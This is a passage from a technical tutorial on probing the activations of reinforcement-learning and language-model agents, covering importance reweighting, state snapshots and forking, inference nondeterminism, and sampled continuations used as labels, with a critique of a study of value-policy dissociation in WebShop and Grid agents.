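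A nearly empty cell does lower the effective sample size. If one state has to represent a quarter of the target population, its weight is 250 when the weights add up to 1,000, and the effective sample size is at most 1,000² / 250² = 16. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives the extreme case of averaging over the part of a bell curve more than five standard deviations above its centre. Sampling from the whole curve yields about three usable draws in ten million. Sampling only from the region of interest, using a distribution with a shape close to the target's, keeps a large fraction of the draws. For an agent, the equivalent is to record more episodes in the conditions that produce the rare states.

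### Reweighting from one policy to another

The log may also come from a policy other than the one under study, such as an earlier version of the agent or a policy that acts at random. An analyst can feed the logged histories to the network under study and record its activations, but the histories are still those the other policy produced, and they appear as often as they occurred under that policy.

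The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows. The environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio. With μ as the recording policy and π as the target policy, the weight of an episode of T steps is

w = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ), with t running from 1 to T.

In an invented example, the recording policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy picks one of them 90% of the time. The ratio for a step is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 if the recording policy took the action the target policy favours, and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 if it took the other. The average ratio is 1, and the average squared ratio is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. Over ten steps, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. The effective sample size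 is therefore about the number of episodes divided by 141, which is about 7 for 1,000 episodes. At 20 steps, the length of the robot's usual episodes, an effective sample size of one would require nearly 20,000 episodes.

The loss is so large because the two policies mostly produce different episodes. The target policy takes the favoured action ten times in a row in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its episodes. The recording policy does so in one episode in 1,024, and there is a 38% chance that a log of 1,000 episodes contains no such episode. The weights in a log without one would look more even than they should, and the effective sample size computed from them would be too high. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also treats effective sample size as unreliable when the weights are heavy-tailed, because the formula depends on their variance.

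Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, named this problem the curse of horizon and gave an example in which it is avoidable. The states form a circle. If the recording policy moves clockwise 90% of the time and the target policy moves anticlockwise 90% of the time, the squared ratio averages 8.1 for one step and more than a billion for ten. But by symmetry, each policy spends equal time in every state, so an analyst estimating an average over states, such as a probe's accuracy, could leave every state's weight at 1.

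### Correcting the distribution of states

This suggests weighting each state by how often the two policies visit it, without regard to the route. The method is called stationary-distribution correction. The weight for a state s and action a is

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a),

where d_π is the target policy's occupancy of the pair and d_D is the pair's share of the log. The difficulty is that nobody has observed d_π. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, found a way to estimate the ratio without it.

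Their derivation begins with one pair that has a share m of the log and a share n of the target policy's visits. The number x that minimises ½mx² − nx is n/m, which is the weight the analyst needs. A pair that makes up 20% of the log and 60% of the target's visits gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Adding up over all pairs gives a quantity to minimise:

½ × (average of x² over the log) − (average of x over the target policy's visits).

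The log supplies the first average but not the second. Nachum and colleagues therefore replace x with a new function ν, defined so that

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ × E(ν(s′, a′)).

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the target policy's choice there, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. When x is summed with these discounts along the target policy's episodes, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the ν of the next step. Only the first ν remains, so the second average becomes (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start of an episode. The analyst can compute this from a sample of starting states and the target policy's choices in them. After fitting ν, the analyst gets the weights from the definition of x, and no step of the method multiplies ratios over an episode.

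The method also works when the log comes from several unknown policies. It still fails if the log lacks any state-action pair that the target policy visits, and the weights must have an upper limit. The analyst needs samples of starting states and must be able to query the target policy. The recorded state must also be Markov, meaning that it contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.

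Discounting also changes the population by giving later steps less weight. With γ = 0.95, the robot's twentieth step, where it chooses at the door, counts 0.95¹⁹ = 38% as much as its first. *GenDICE* (2020) describes a related method that also works without discounting, and notes that the method of Liu and colleagues requires a single recording policy that the analyst knows.

### Histories that never repeat

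The Markov requirement is a serious obstacle for agents with memory. The robot's position at the door is not a Markov state, because the robot's next action can depend on the light it saw earlier. Treating the whole history as the state satisfies the requirement but brings back the original problem. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that the ratio of two policies' occupancies of a history is exactly the product of their step ratios. A history lists every action taken, so only one route leads to it. A language-model agent's histories also almost never repeat, so the log has almost no recurring states whose frequencies an analyst could compare.

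A log can cover every underlying state and still be nearly useless for evaluating a policy whose histories it lacks. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructed an example with two lanes that look identical. At each step, an agent either continues in its lane or passes through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. It is unknown which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The target policy always continues, so its reward depends on that lane, but a recorded episode provides no evidence of which lane it is if the agent passed through any gate.

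The recording policy visits each lane at least a third of the time and gives every action a probability of at least one in six. Even so, estimating the target policy's reward with 90% confidence takes 43 recorded episodes when episodes have 4 steps and 143,982 when they have 24. Seven fresh episodes from the target policy would be enough at either length. Jajoo designed this example as a worst case and studied rewards rather than probes, but the result is a strong reason to run the target policy whenever possible.

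When it isn't, the analyst has to weight by coarse features that do recur, such as the step number, the type of page or whether the last action failed. Pavse and Hanna (2022) prove in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* that grouping states in this way never increases the variance of the true ratios. In their example, two policies prefer different but equivalent states, with ratios near 0 and 100. Merging the two states gives a ratio of 1.

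Pavse and Hanna require merged states to give the same reward for each action. Their method of estimating the ratios also requires that the states lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, and that the target policy act identically in them. They acknowledge that these last two conditions may be hard to check, but their estimates were accurate even in tasks where the conditions may not have held. For a probe, the condition corresponding to equal reward is that the probe be equally accurate on every state in the group.

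The door example shows how this can fail. Suppose the target policy ignores the light and goes left or right at random, so that all four combinations of side and lock are equally common. An analyst who groups states only by arrival side finds that both policies arrive on each side half the time, and gives every state a weight of 1. The side-only probe's estimated accuracy stays at 95%, although its actual accuracy under the target policy would be 50%. When the agent arrives on the left, the probe is right if the door is locked and wrong if it is open, and the proportions of locked and open doors differ greatly between the two policies. Grouping by both side and lock would correct the estimate.

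### Correlates missing from the log

An analyst can balance the lock and the side because the log records both. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how misleading a result can be when the analysis leaves out an important variable. They gave each of 80,036 coding-agent runs a score equal to the same model's failure rate on the same task. This score uses nothing from the run itself, yet it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.945. Among runs of the same model on the same task, the AUROC was 0.5 because every run had the same score. In the data sets they studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall figure were between different tasks or models. They could discover this because the data identified the task and included repeated attempts.

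Reweighting can fail to remove a confound that the log doesn't record. Suppose the robot raises its gripper on the way to the door in 90% of episodes with a locked door and 10% of episodes with an open one, whichever side it takes, and the log omits the gripper's position. Balancing lock and side leaves those percentages unchanged. A probe that detects only the gripper therefore scores 90% both before and after weighting, and the analyst has no sign that anything is wrong.

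If the log included the gripper, the analyst could balance all eight combinations of lock, side and gripper. The effective sample size would fall from 190 to about 68, with two or three states in each of the rarest combinations.

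## Saving and restoring a decision point

When a log has too few states of some kind, the analyst can produce more by branching from states the robot reached itself. The saved state must be complete enough that restarting the robot from it, with nothing changed, reproduces the original run. If anything is missing, a branch can differ from the original run for that reason alone, and the analyst may mistake the difference for the effect of a deliberate change.

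### What to save

Restoring a decision point in a physics simulation requires more than the position of every object. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, a simulator of two-dimensional physics puzzles for language-model agents. Its snapshots contain the objects' positions, velocities and physical properties, the physics solver's settings, the current contacts, and counters of how long each contact has lasted. The counters matter because many puzzles require two objects to stay in contact for a set time. Suppose a ball must rest on the ground for three seconds and has been there for two. If a snapshot restored the ball's position but reset the counter, the branch would need three more seconds of contact while the original run needed one, so the two runs would no longer be a matched pair.

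The table lists what the analyst would save when the robot arrives at the door, with invented details.

| What to save | At the door | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| World state | Positions, speeds and the lock | The robot faces a different scene |
| Random-number state | How far the simulator has read through the random sequence that decides when the key jams | The key jams on different attempts |
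| Pending events | A timer that will dim the corridor lamp in two seconds | The lamp dims late or never |
| Tool and file side effects | A map file the robot wrote on its way | The robot reads an empty or later map |
| Memory | The network's recurrent memory or, for a language-model agent, the exact tokens in its context | The robot loses what it knew about the light |
| Sampling settings | The settings and random numbers the policy uses to draw an action | The robot draws its actions differently |
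| Clock | The simulated time | Timers and time limits run out at the wrong moment |

Tokens are the numbered pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The analyst should save the tokens and not only the text, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. If the model wrote a word as two tokens and the restoring software converts it to one, the model receives a different input.

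Random numbers are easy to restore incorrectly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in an environment where tool calls fail at random. It used a scripted policy in place of a model, so only the environment could vary. It saved 24 states, restored each in a new process started with the original random seed, and compared the results with the original run. The restored runs diverged from the original for 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and for 20 when 20% failed.

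A seed determines a sequence of random numbers. The original run had already used some of them before the save, but the restored process started again at the beginning of the sequence. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, every restored run matched the original. A hash, a short fingerprint of the saved data, had not detected the problem because it covered only the snapshot's contents, which did not include the position.

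### When to save

In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) test customer-service agents on conversations in which a second language model plays the customer. Their software saves the state just before each customer turn, so they can substitute a different message without altering anything before it. The saved state includes the conversation with all its tool calls, the internal states of the agent and the simulated customer, the tool database, the task, the random seed, several counters, and a record of whose turn it is.

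Nakash and colleagues want varied conversations that expose failures, so small departures from the original run matter little to them. Comparing activations requires a closer match, so an analyst should check that the snapshot restores the random number generator's position in its sequence as well as its seed.

Interphyre can save a state when a chosen physical event occurs, such as two objects touching or a ball passing a certain height. Chandra and colleagues prefer this to saving at a fixed step, because the same collision happens at different steps in different versions of a puzzle. In the robot's second building, where episodes last 6 or 24 steps, saving when the robot reaches the door would give comparable states, while saving at step 6 would record it at the door in some episodes and walking in circles in others.

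### Snapshots, replay and live forking

A full snapshot writes the state to storage, and the analyst loads it to start each branch. The snapshot can survive a restart of the computer, and loading it doesn't require repeating the episode. But it contains only what its designers thought to include, and a restore can fail silently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp encountered a silent failure in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. They copied saved database files back into place, but the environment kept using a database it held in memory and reported no error. Comparing the database contents revealed the problem. After they reset the cached database, all 25 restored copies gave identical results.

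Replay starts from the beginning of the episode and repeats the logged actions. It needs little storage and can rebuild things a snapshot would miss, including the position in the random sequence. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's seeded test, the replayed states matched the original run in all 24 cases. Replay works only if the environment responds identically each time. It also repeats side effects, so an agent that sent an email in the original episode would send it again.

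Replay takes longer as the episode grows. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) describes a simulator that rebuilds a state from a log of changes in time proportional to the number of steps. That is fast for the robot's 20 steps but slow for an agent that has been compiling software for hours.

The analyst must replay the recorded actions rather than ask the model to choose again, because it might choose differently. The analyst should also check the state at the end. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Min and colleagues rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points by repeating recorded actions. Min and colleagues checked a hash of the recipe for each state, but did not measure whether the resulting states matched.

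Live forking copies a running sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's tools run. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that copies the sandbox's processes, memory, files and internal network connections together. The copies share memory at first. When one changes a block of memory, the system gives it a private copy of that block, so each branch uses extra memory only for what it has changed.

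Guo and colleagues timed saved sessions and live forks on a chip-design program. For the smaller of two designs, saving the session to disk and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds, and a live fork took 1.03 seconds. For the larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. Loading took 75.1 of the 86.5 seconds, so starting 100 branches of the smaller design one after another from a single saved file would take about two hours, compared with less than two minutes for 100 forks.

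Forking also saved memory, but the saving shrank as the branches diverged. With six branches of the smaller design, forking cut memory use from 25.1 to 7.5 gigabytes immediately after the fork, and from 27.9 to 12.2 after each branch had made its own edits. For the larger design, the saving shrank from 72% to 34%. All these measurements exclude the language model, because Guo and colleagues replayed fixed sequences of tool operations. If the model takes a minute at each step, faster copying will shorten the whole experiment much less than it shortens a replay.

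Many earlier systems for live forking wrote the full memory to disk or required changes to the operating system's kernel. TimeTravelContainer avoids both and doesn't need administrator rights. Because a fork copies memory as it stands, it should also preserve the positions of random-number generators and cached databases inside the sandbox. It can't copy anything outside the sandbox, such as a remote server.

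For a heavy environment, an analyst could create the branches by forking and replay a few episodes from the start as an independent check. For the robot's short simulated episodes, replay alone would be enough.

### Branching on a live website

An analyst can't restore a live website to an earlier state. Its prices and stock change, other people use it, and its servers keep records of the agent's visit. Running several branches there could also place several orders.

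Even when the website's state can't be restored, the analyst can still compare single steps, because the model's input is available. The analyst feeds the model the saved history, with or without a changed observation, and records its activations and next action. The branch ends when the agent acts, since nobody knows how the site would have responded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment of this kind by Sinha and colleagues, who replayed the hundredth turn of a task with different rates of error in the earlier turns.

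A branch can continue for longer if the analyst has saved copies of the pages. The analyst serves the saved page when the agent makes a recorded request and stops the branch when it makes any other request. Branches can then follow only routes that somebody has already taken, so the method favours familiar behaviour. A simulated site, such as WebShop, allows full branching, but the results then describe the agent's behaviour on the simulation.

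### Recording the activations

The analyst can copy activations while the model generates text, or save the tokens and run them through the model again later. The second method is convenient because the fastest software for generating text often gives little access to activations.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied when language models decide to call a tool. They generated each response with vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, and saved the text with markers for important positions. They then ran the prompt and response through the model in one further pass and copied the activations at those positions.

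This works because of causal attention, which means a language model computes each token's activations only from that token and earlier ones. The activations at the fiftieth token are therefore the same in principle whether the model has just generated that token or is processing it as part of a finished text of 5,000 tokens.

The two methods agree, apart from rounding, only if the second pass uses the same weights and the same tokens in the same positions. Some agents can break this condition by dropping or summarizing old messages when the context fills up, or by deleting the model's earlier reasoning before each new turn. The final transcript then differs from the model's input at an earlier step, so the analyst should save the complete input at every step and run a separate pass on each one.

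If a network has recurrent memory, as the robot's might, the second pass must start from the saved memory and process the observations in order. Starting at the door with an empty memory would remove the information about the light that the analyst wants to find.

The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. Esakkiraja and colleagues recorded activations at the last position before the reasoning, at its start, at several points along it, at its end, and at the first token after it. Before any reasoning, their best probes predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUROC was lower at about 5% of the way through the reasoning and close to 1 by the end. An analyst who recorded only the early reasoning would have concluded that the decision was much harder to decode.

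A probe at the end of the reasoning could be detecting a decision the model has already written down. Probing before the reasoning avoids this, but the raw-input baseline is still needed because some prompts in one of the benchmarks offered no tools.

For branching, the last token before the model responds is the most useful starting point, because everything up to it comes from the saved history. The end of the reasoning and the first token of the action are worth recording too. Branches can produce reasoning of different lengths, so the analyst should match positions by role rather than token number.

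### Why the same input can give different numbers

Even a perfect restore may not reproduce the activations exactly. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A network performs many additions, and graphics processors can split them up in different ways.

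Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model can give different results for the same input mainly because the batch size changes. Batch size is the number of requests the server processes together, so it depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. It affects how the processor divides its sums. Another common explanation is that the processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this is not the main cause, because the model gives identical results if the server receives exactly the same set of requests.

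The effect can be large enough to change the text. *The Unseen Variable* reports that Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions at temperature 0 from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. At that setting the model always picks its most probable token, so the completions should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 were identical when the lab used replacement routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size.

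Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences affect test scores. They ran four models, also without random sampling, on 12 combinations of two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics test, across the 12 combinations. BF16 and FP16 store each number in 16 bits, and FP32 uses 32.

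| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The test has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger mathematics test, the first model's figure in BF16 was 1.04 points. The length of its responses varied much more than its scores, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on AIME'24.

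The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, so a small error has many chances to change a token. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The two runs therefore chose different tokens, and each continued from a different text after that.

Branching can itself create these conditions. If the analyst ran the original episode alone and then runs 40 branches together, the batch size changes. Branches from one parent also share a long history, and servers often store and reuse their calculations for a shared opening. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists this kind of cache and varying batch sizes as reasons why the SGLang serving program's output varies at temperature 0. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds processor models,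 drivers and library updates as causes, and notes that deterministic routines are generally slower.

The analyst can therefore reduce the variation by using the same hardware, software and batch size for every recording, and by computing in 32 bits. LayerCast, a program by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32. A second pass over saved tokens prevents small errors from changing the text, so only the rounding differences in the activations remain.

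Providers' servers offer much less control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with random sampling on and the seed unchanged, and none of four comparable calls returned the same text as before. A model they served themselves reproduced all 34 calls exactly. The hosted sample is tiny. Analysts who record activations usually have to run the agent's model themselves, so the problem is more likely to come from a hosted model in another role, such as the simulated customer.

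### Testing the restore with unchanged branches

Before changing anything at a branch, the analyst should test the whole procedure with unchanged branches:

1. Save the parent state, then let the original episode continue while recording its observations, tokens and activations.
2. Restore the parent state several times with no change, and record each branch in the same way.
3. Compare every branch with the original, checking observations and tool results first, then tokens, then activations.

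If the observations differ, the saved state is probably incomplete. If the observations match but the tokens don't, the cause may be sampling or rounding. Activations are directly comparable only up to the first token that differs, because after that the network is processing different text.

A simple measure of the difference in activations is

D = ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖,

where g is the list of activations from the original, g′ is the list from the branch, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow in space. The values of D in unchanged branches give the noise floor, the amount of difference that appears without any deliberate change.

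Suppose the analyst restores 20 of the robot's states five times each. In 95 of the 100 unchanged branches, D is at most 0.4%, so the analyst takes 0.4% as the noise floor. If changing the light gives a D of 5%, restoring and rounding are unlikely to explain it. If repainting the corridor gives 0.3%, the analyst has no evidence that the network responded to the paint. The analyst should calculate a separate floor for each layer and token position. The probe's score should also have its own floor, because a small overall difference could lie mostly in the direction the probe reads.

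Restored copies have to be compared with the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each state five times with the same seed, the five copies matched one another for all 24 states, including those where the copies diverged from the original. Every copy had restarted the random sequence at the same wrong place. An analyst who compared only the copies would have found a noise floor of zero and missed the fault. If the original is no longer available, a state rebuilt by replay can take its place.

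Checking only whether the agent succeeds can miss the same fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's scripted policy retried failed calls until they worked, so every restored run ended with the same result, even when the sequence of failures differed.

The test should include many parent states, because a missing item may matter in only some of them. If the states were a random sample, 24 matches out of 24 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. It also helps to make a small deliberate change and confirm that the comparison detects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp altered single fields in saved states and detected all 45 alterations, but they point out that this check can't reveal something the snapshot never contained.

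## Running many continuations from one state

Once a restored state reproduces the original run, the analyst can start many runs from it and let the agent continue with fresh random numbers. These continuation branches add nothing to the recording of the parent state, because the network computed those activations from the history that all the branches share. Forty branches from one state at the door therefore give forty endings but only one list of activations for that state.

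The endings improve the label for those activations. Suppose we extend the robot's episode so that, at a locked door, it has time for a second attempt if the first fails. It gets through before time runs out in 55% of runs if it tries the key first and in 45% if it pushes first. A free episode contains only one first action and one ending, so an episode that began with the key would label the key 1 or 0 and leave pushing unlabeled. With 40 branches for each first action, the analyst can estimate both chances and train a probe to predict the better action. The analyst can also use these branches to estimate the chance of any later event, such as the robot dropping its key.

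A label from a single ending is much cruder than a failure rate estimated from many continuations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cut coding-agent runs after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and tested whether a linear probe could predict the run's ending from each cut. If a run has a 55% chance of failing at the cut, even a probe that estimates this chance perfectly will predict the ending correctly only 55% of the time. Extra continuations from each cut would show whether a low score came from a poor probe or from endings that were still undecided.

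Running more continuations from the same states doesn't separate variables that are correlated across those states. Suppose the key is the better choice at every locked door and pushing is better at every open one. Branching 80 times from each of the 1,000 recorded states gives 80,000 runs, but still only 25 of the states are open doors reached on the left. A probe that reads only the arrival side still picks the better action in 950 states. The branches also don't add independent states, so each one belongs in the same set, training or test, as the episode it branched from.

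Continuations can also supply control variables. *Fresh in memory* (2025) generated 20 short continuations at each token position and measured how uncertain and varied they were. An analyst could balance states on these measures to check that a probe isn't just detecting the model's general uncertainty about what comes next.

### Rollouts in reinforcement learning

The procedure comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) describes a version called "vine". The researchers ran the policy to produce trunk episodes, chose some of the states it reached, tried several actions from each, and followed every action with a short run called a rollout. The average reward after an action estimates its action value, which is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following the policy.

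Schulman and colleagues used these estimates to improve the policy. For the same number of estimates, the vine method compared actions with much less noise than ordinary episodes did, but it needed far more simulator calls and a simulator that could return to any chosen state.

Returning a language model to an earlier state is easy when the state is only text. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) fed a partly written solution to a maths problem back into the model and sampled new endings. They used 9 continuations per reasoning step during training and 256 to compute a reference value. Judged against that reference, a separate network trained to predict a solution's probability of success was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps for most of training. *TPPO* (2026) also uses sampled continuations as a reference for such a network, and notes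 that they give estimates rather than exact values.

### Action values in *Represented but Not Used*

Luo and colleagues used continuations to study why language-model agents make poor choices. They had noticed agents moving back and forth between the same places even after seeing information that should have changed their next move. An agent might do this because its network never computes which action is better, or because it does but the result doesn't determine the agent's choice.

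They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map with hidden obstacles, and its prompt lists every cell it has seen. In WebShop, the simulated shopping site, the agent has 15 steps to buy a product that fits an instruction, and it earns a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well the product matches.

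The branching took place only in WebShop, in five steps:

1. Run the agent greedily, so that it always picks its most probable next token. Find pages that offer at least two products and where the agent's own choice is a valid click on one of them.
2. Sample 48 actions on that page. Keep the page only if at least eight are valid product clicks, at least one matches the greedy choice and at least one is a different product.
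3. Take the greedy choice and up to two of the most frequent alternatives as candidates.
4. Sample 40 continuations after each candidate and average their final rewards.
5. Pair the candidates, and drop pairs with equal averages.

The researchers recorded the activations from the prompt, before the model generated any reasoning or action. For each candidate, they averaged the activations over the tokens of its product code in the list of allowed clicks. They trained a linear classifier, which they call a readout, on the difference between two candidates' activations to predict which had the higher average reward.

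Luo and colleagues labeled the Grid moves without running continuations. They scored each move by the length of the shortest path from the next cell to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. The readout predicted all four scores from the last token of the prompt. A move in Grid is therefore "wrong" if another move leaves a shorter path by this measure, whatever the agent would have done next. The 7-billion-parameter model reached the goal on only 12.6% of maps, so it might often have failed after either move. In those cases, labels based on continuations would have been the same for both moves.

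The readout ranked moves well in Grid, even when a known obstacle forced a detour and counting rows and columns in a straight line gave the wrong order. In WebShop, it ordered roughly 80% of pairs correctly. The baseline there was already strong. It ranked products by the words they shared with the shopping instruction, giving rarer words more weight.

The table compares the readout with the agent's greedy choice in the same states. Luo and colleagues' figures for the first, second and fourth outcomes determine the figure for the third, apart from rounding.

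| | Both right | Only the readout right | Only the agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

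The readout was right and the agent was wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of Grid states and 39.8% to 43.9% of WebShop states. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation and conclude that the agents can represent the values of actions without reliably using them. The strength of the WebShop evidence for that conclusion depends partly on how the researchers made the labels.

### How often 40 continuations give the wrong order

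If an action succeeds with probability θ, the success rate over n runs has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. For the robot's two options, with success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the standard error of the difference over 40 runs each is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = 0.111.

The true difference of 0.10 is only 0.90 standard errors, so under the normal approximation the worse action scores higher about 18% of the time. The exact figure is 16%, with ties in another 6% of cases. If the analyst drops ties, as Luo and colleagues did, about 17% of the remaining labels are wrong.

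| True success rates | 9 runs per action | 40 runs per action | 256 runs per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 33% wrong | 18% | 1% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 19% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These errors limit a probe's measured accuracy. If two actions have true average rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 and each is run 40 times, a probe that always identifies the better action would score about 82%. A probe that is right 90% of the time would score 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 18% = 75.6%. WebShop's rewards are graded, so they are at most as variable as success-or-failure rewards with the same average. Even so, a score of about 80% could come from an excellent probe on pairs with similar rewards or a mediocre one on pairs with very different rewards. Reporting accuracy separately for small and large reward differences would help distinguish these cases.

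The analyst can estimate the error rate by running a second set of 40 continuations for each action. If 18% of labels are wrong, the two sets will give the same order for about 70% of pairs (0.82² + 0.18²).

Random label errors can't explain why the readout did better than the agent. A wrong label affects both scores equally when the two agree on a pair, and counts the wrong one as correct when they disagree. The 7-billion-parameter model and its readout disagreed in 43.9 + 8.3 = 52.2% of WebShop states. If 10% of the labels were reversed at random, only the readout would have been right in 48.4% of states and only the agent in 3.9%, a wider gap than the one in the table.

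Schulman and colleagues reduced the noise without adding runs by using the same random sequence in the branches they compared, a technique called common random numbers. Suppose the only chance event at the door is the key jamming, and trying the key first succeeds on every sequence where pushing first succeeds, plus another 10% of all sequences. The standard error of the difference then falls from 0.111 to √(0.1 × 0.9 / 40) = 0.047, and pushing first never has the higher measured success rate. Language-model agents probably benefit less, because once two branches contain different text, the same random number can select unrelated tokens.

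More runs per state also leave less computing time for new states. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained networks to predict a model's average activations over its answer from its activations while reading the prompt. Adding prompts helped more than adding continuations, and eight continuations per prompt gave most of the benefit of sixteen. Although they predicted activations rather than reward, the same trade-off probably applies to probes. This suggests training on many states with a few continuations each, and running many continuations only from the test states, where label errors lower the reported score.

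### Greedy and sampled continuations

An agent can also continue greedily after a branch, choosing the most likely token at each step. In a deterministic environment, every greedy run from the same branch ends the same way unless rounding differences change a token. One run is therefore enough, but its result applies to the greedy policy rather than the policy that samples tokens.

Suppose all the chance at the locked door comes from the robot's own second move, with these invented probabilities.

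| First action | Most likely second move | Other second moves | Sampled success | Greedy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Force the key, 45%: fails | Wiggle it, 30%, or reinsert it, 25%: both succeed | 55% | 0% |
| Push | Take out the key, 45%: succeeds | Push again, 30%, or back away, 25%: both fail | 45% | 100% |

Starting with the key works better when the continuations are sampled, and starting with a push works better when they are greedy. Both labels are correct for the type of continuation used to produce them.

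In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used greedy continuations to train a tool-using model. They ran a greedy trunk episode and branched at up to ten decision points. At each point, they kept the trunk's decision and sampled two alternatives at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The model then continued greedily from each one, and an automatic check marked the result as a success or a failure. They kept at most one pair of a success and a failure per decision point, and collected 1,150 pairs.

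This scheme needs at most 21 complete runs per task, and it suited its purpose of teaching the model to prefer decisions that led to success. The results would be less informative as labels for a probe, because a success might depend on one lucky token later in the greedy run, and the check doesn't measure how close the two decisions were.

Luo and colleagues combined the two methods, judging the agent's greedy choice by the average reward of sampled continuations. A robot that always acts greedily should push first at this door, but sampled labels would mark that choice as wrong. The same may be true of some WebShop states in which only the readout was right, and repeating the comparison with greedy continuations would show how many. If the probe will be used to monitor an agent, the continuations should use that agent's sampling settings. He and Jiralerspong likewise limit their predictions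 to the decoding rule that produced the answers.

### Which states have a label

The WebShop filter keeps only pages where the agent sometimes clicks on a different product. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, and a top-p of 0.9, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. Suppose two product codes differ in one token, and the more likely token has a probability of 82.4%, or odds of 4.68 to 1. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds to 4.68^(1/0.7), or slightly more than 9 to 1, which puts that token's probability above 90%. If top-p is applied after temperature, as it usually is, the other product can never appear in the 48 samples, and the filter drops the page.

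Keeping only the pages where the agent is undecided can greatly inflate the reported share of wrong choices. In an invented set of 1,000 pages, the agent strongly favours one product on 600 and is wrong on 5% of them. On the other 400 it is undecided and wrong half the time. Across the full set, it is wrong on 30 + 200 = 230 pages, or 23%. If only the undecided pages pass the filter, the reported share is 50%.

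The real figures fit this pattern. Adding the two columns in which the agent was right gives 48.7%, 55.2% and 49.9% for the three models in WebShop, about what a coin toss would achieve. The filter doesn't explain why the readout was right much more often on the same pages. But "about 40% of states" refers only to pages where the agent wavered, so the share over all its decisions could be much lower.

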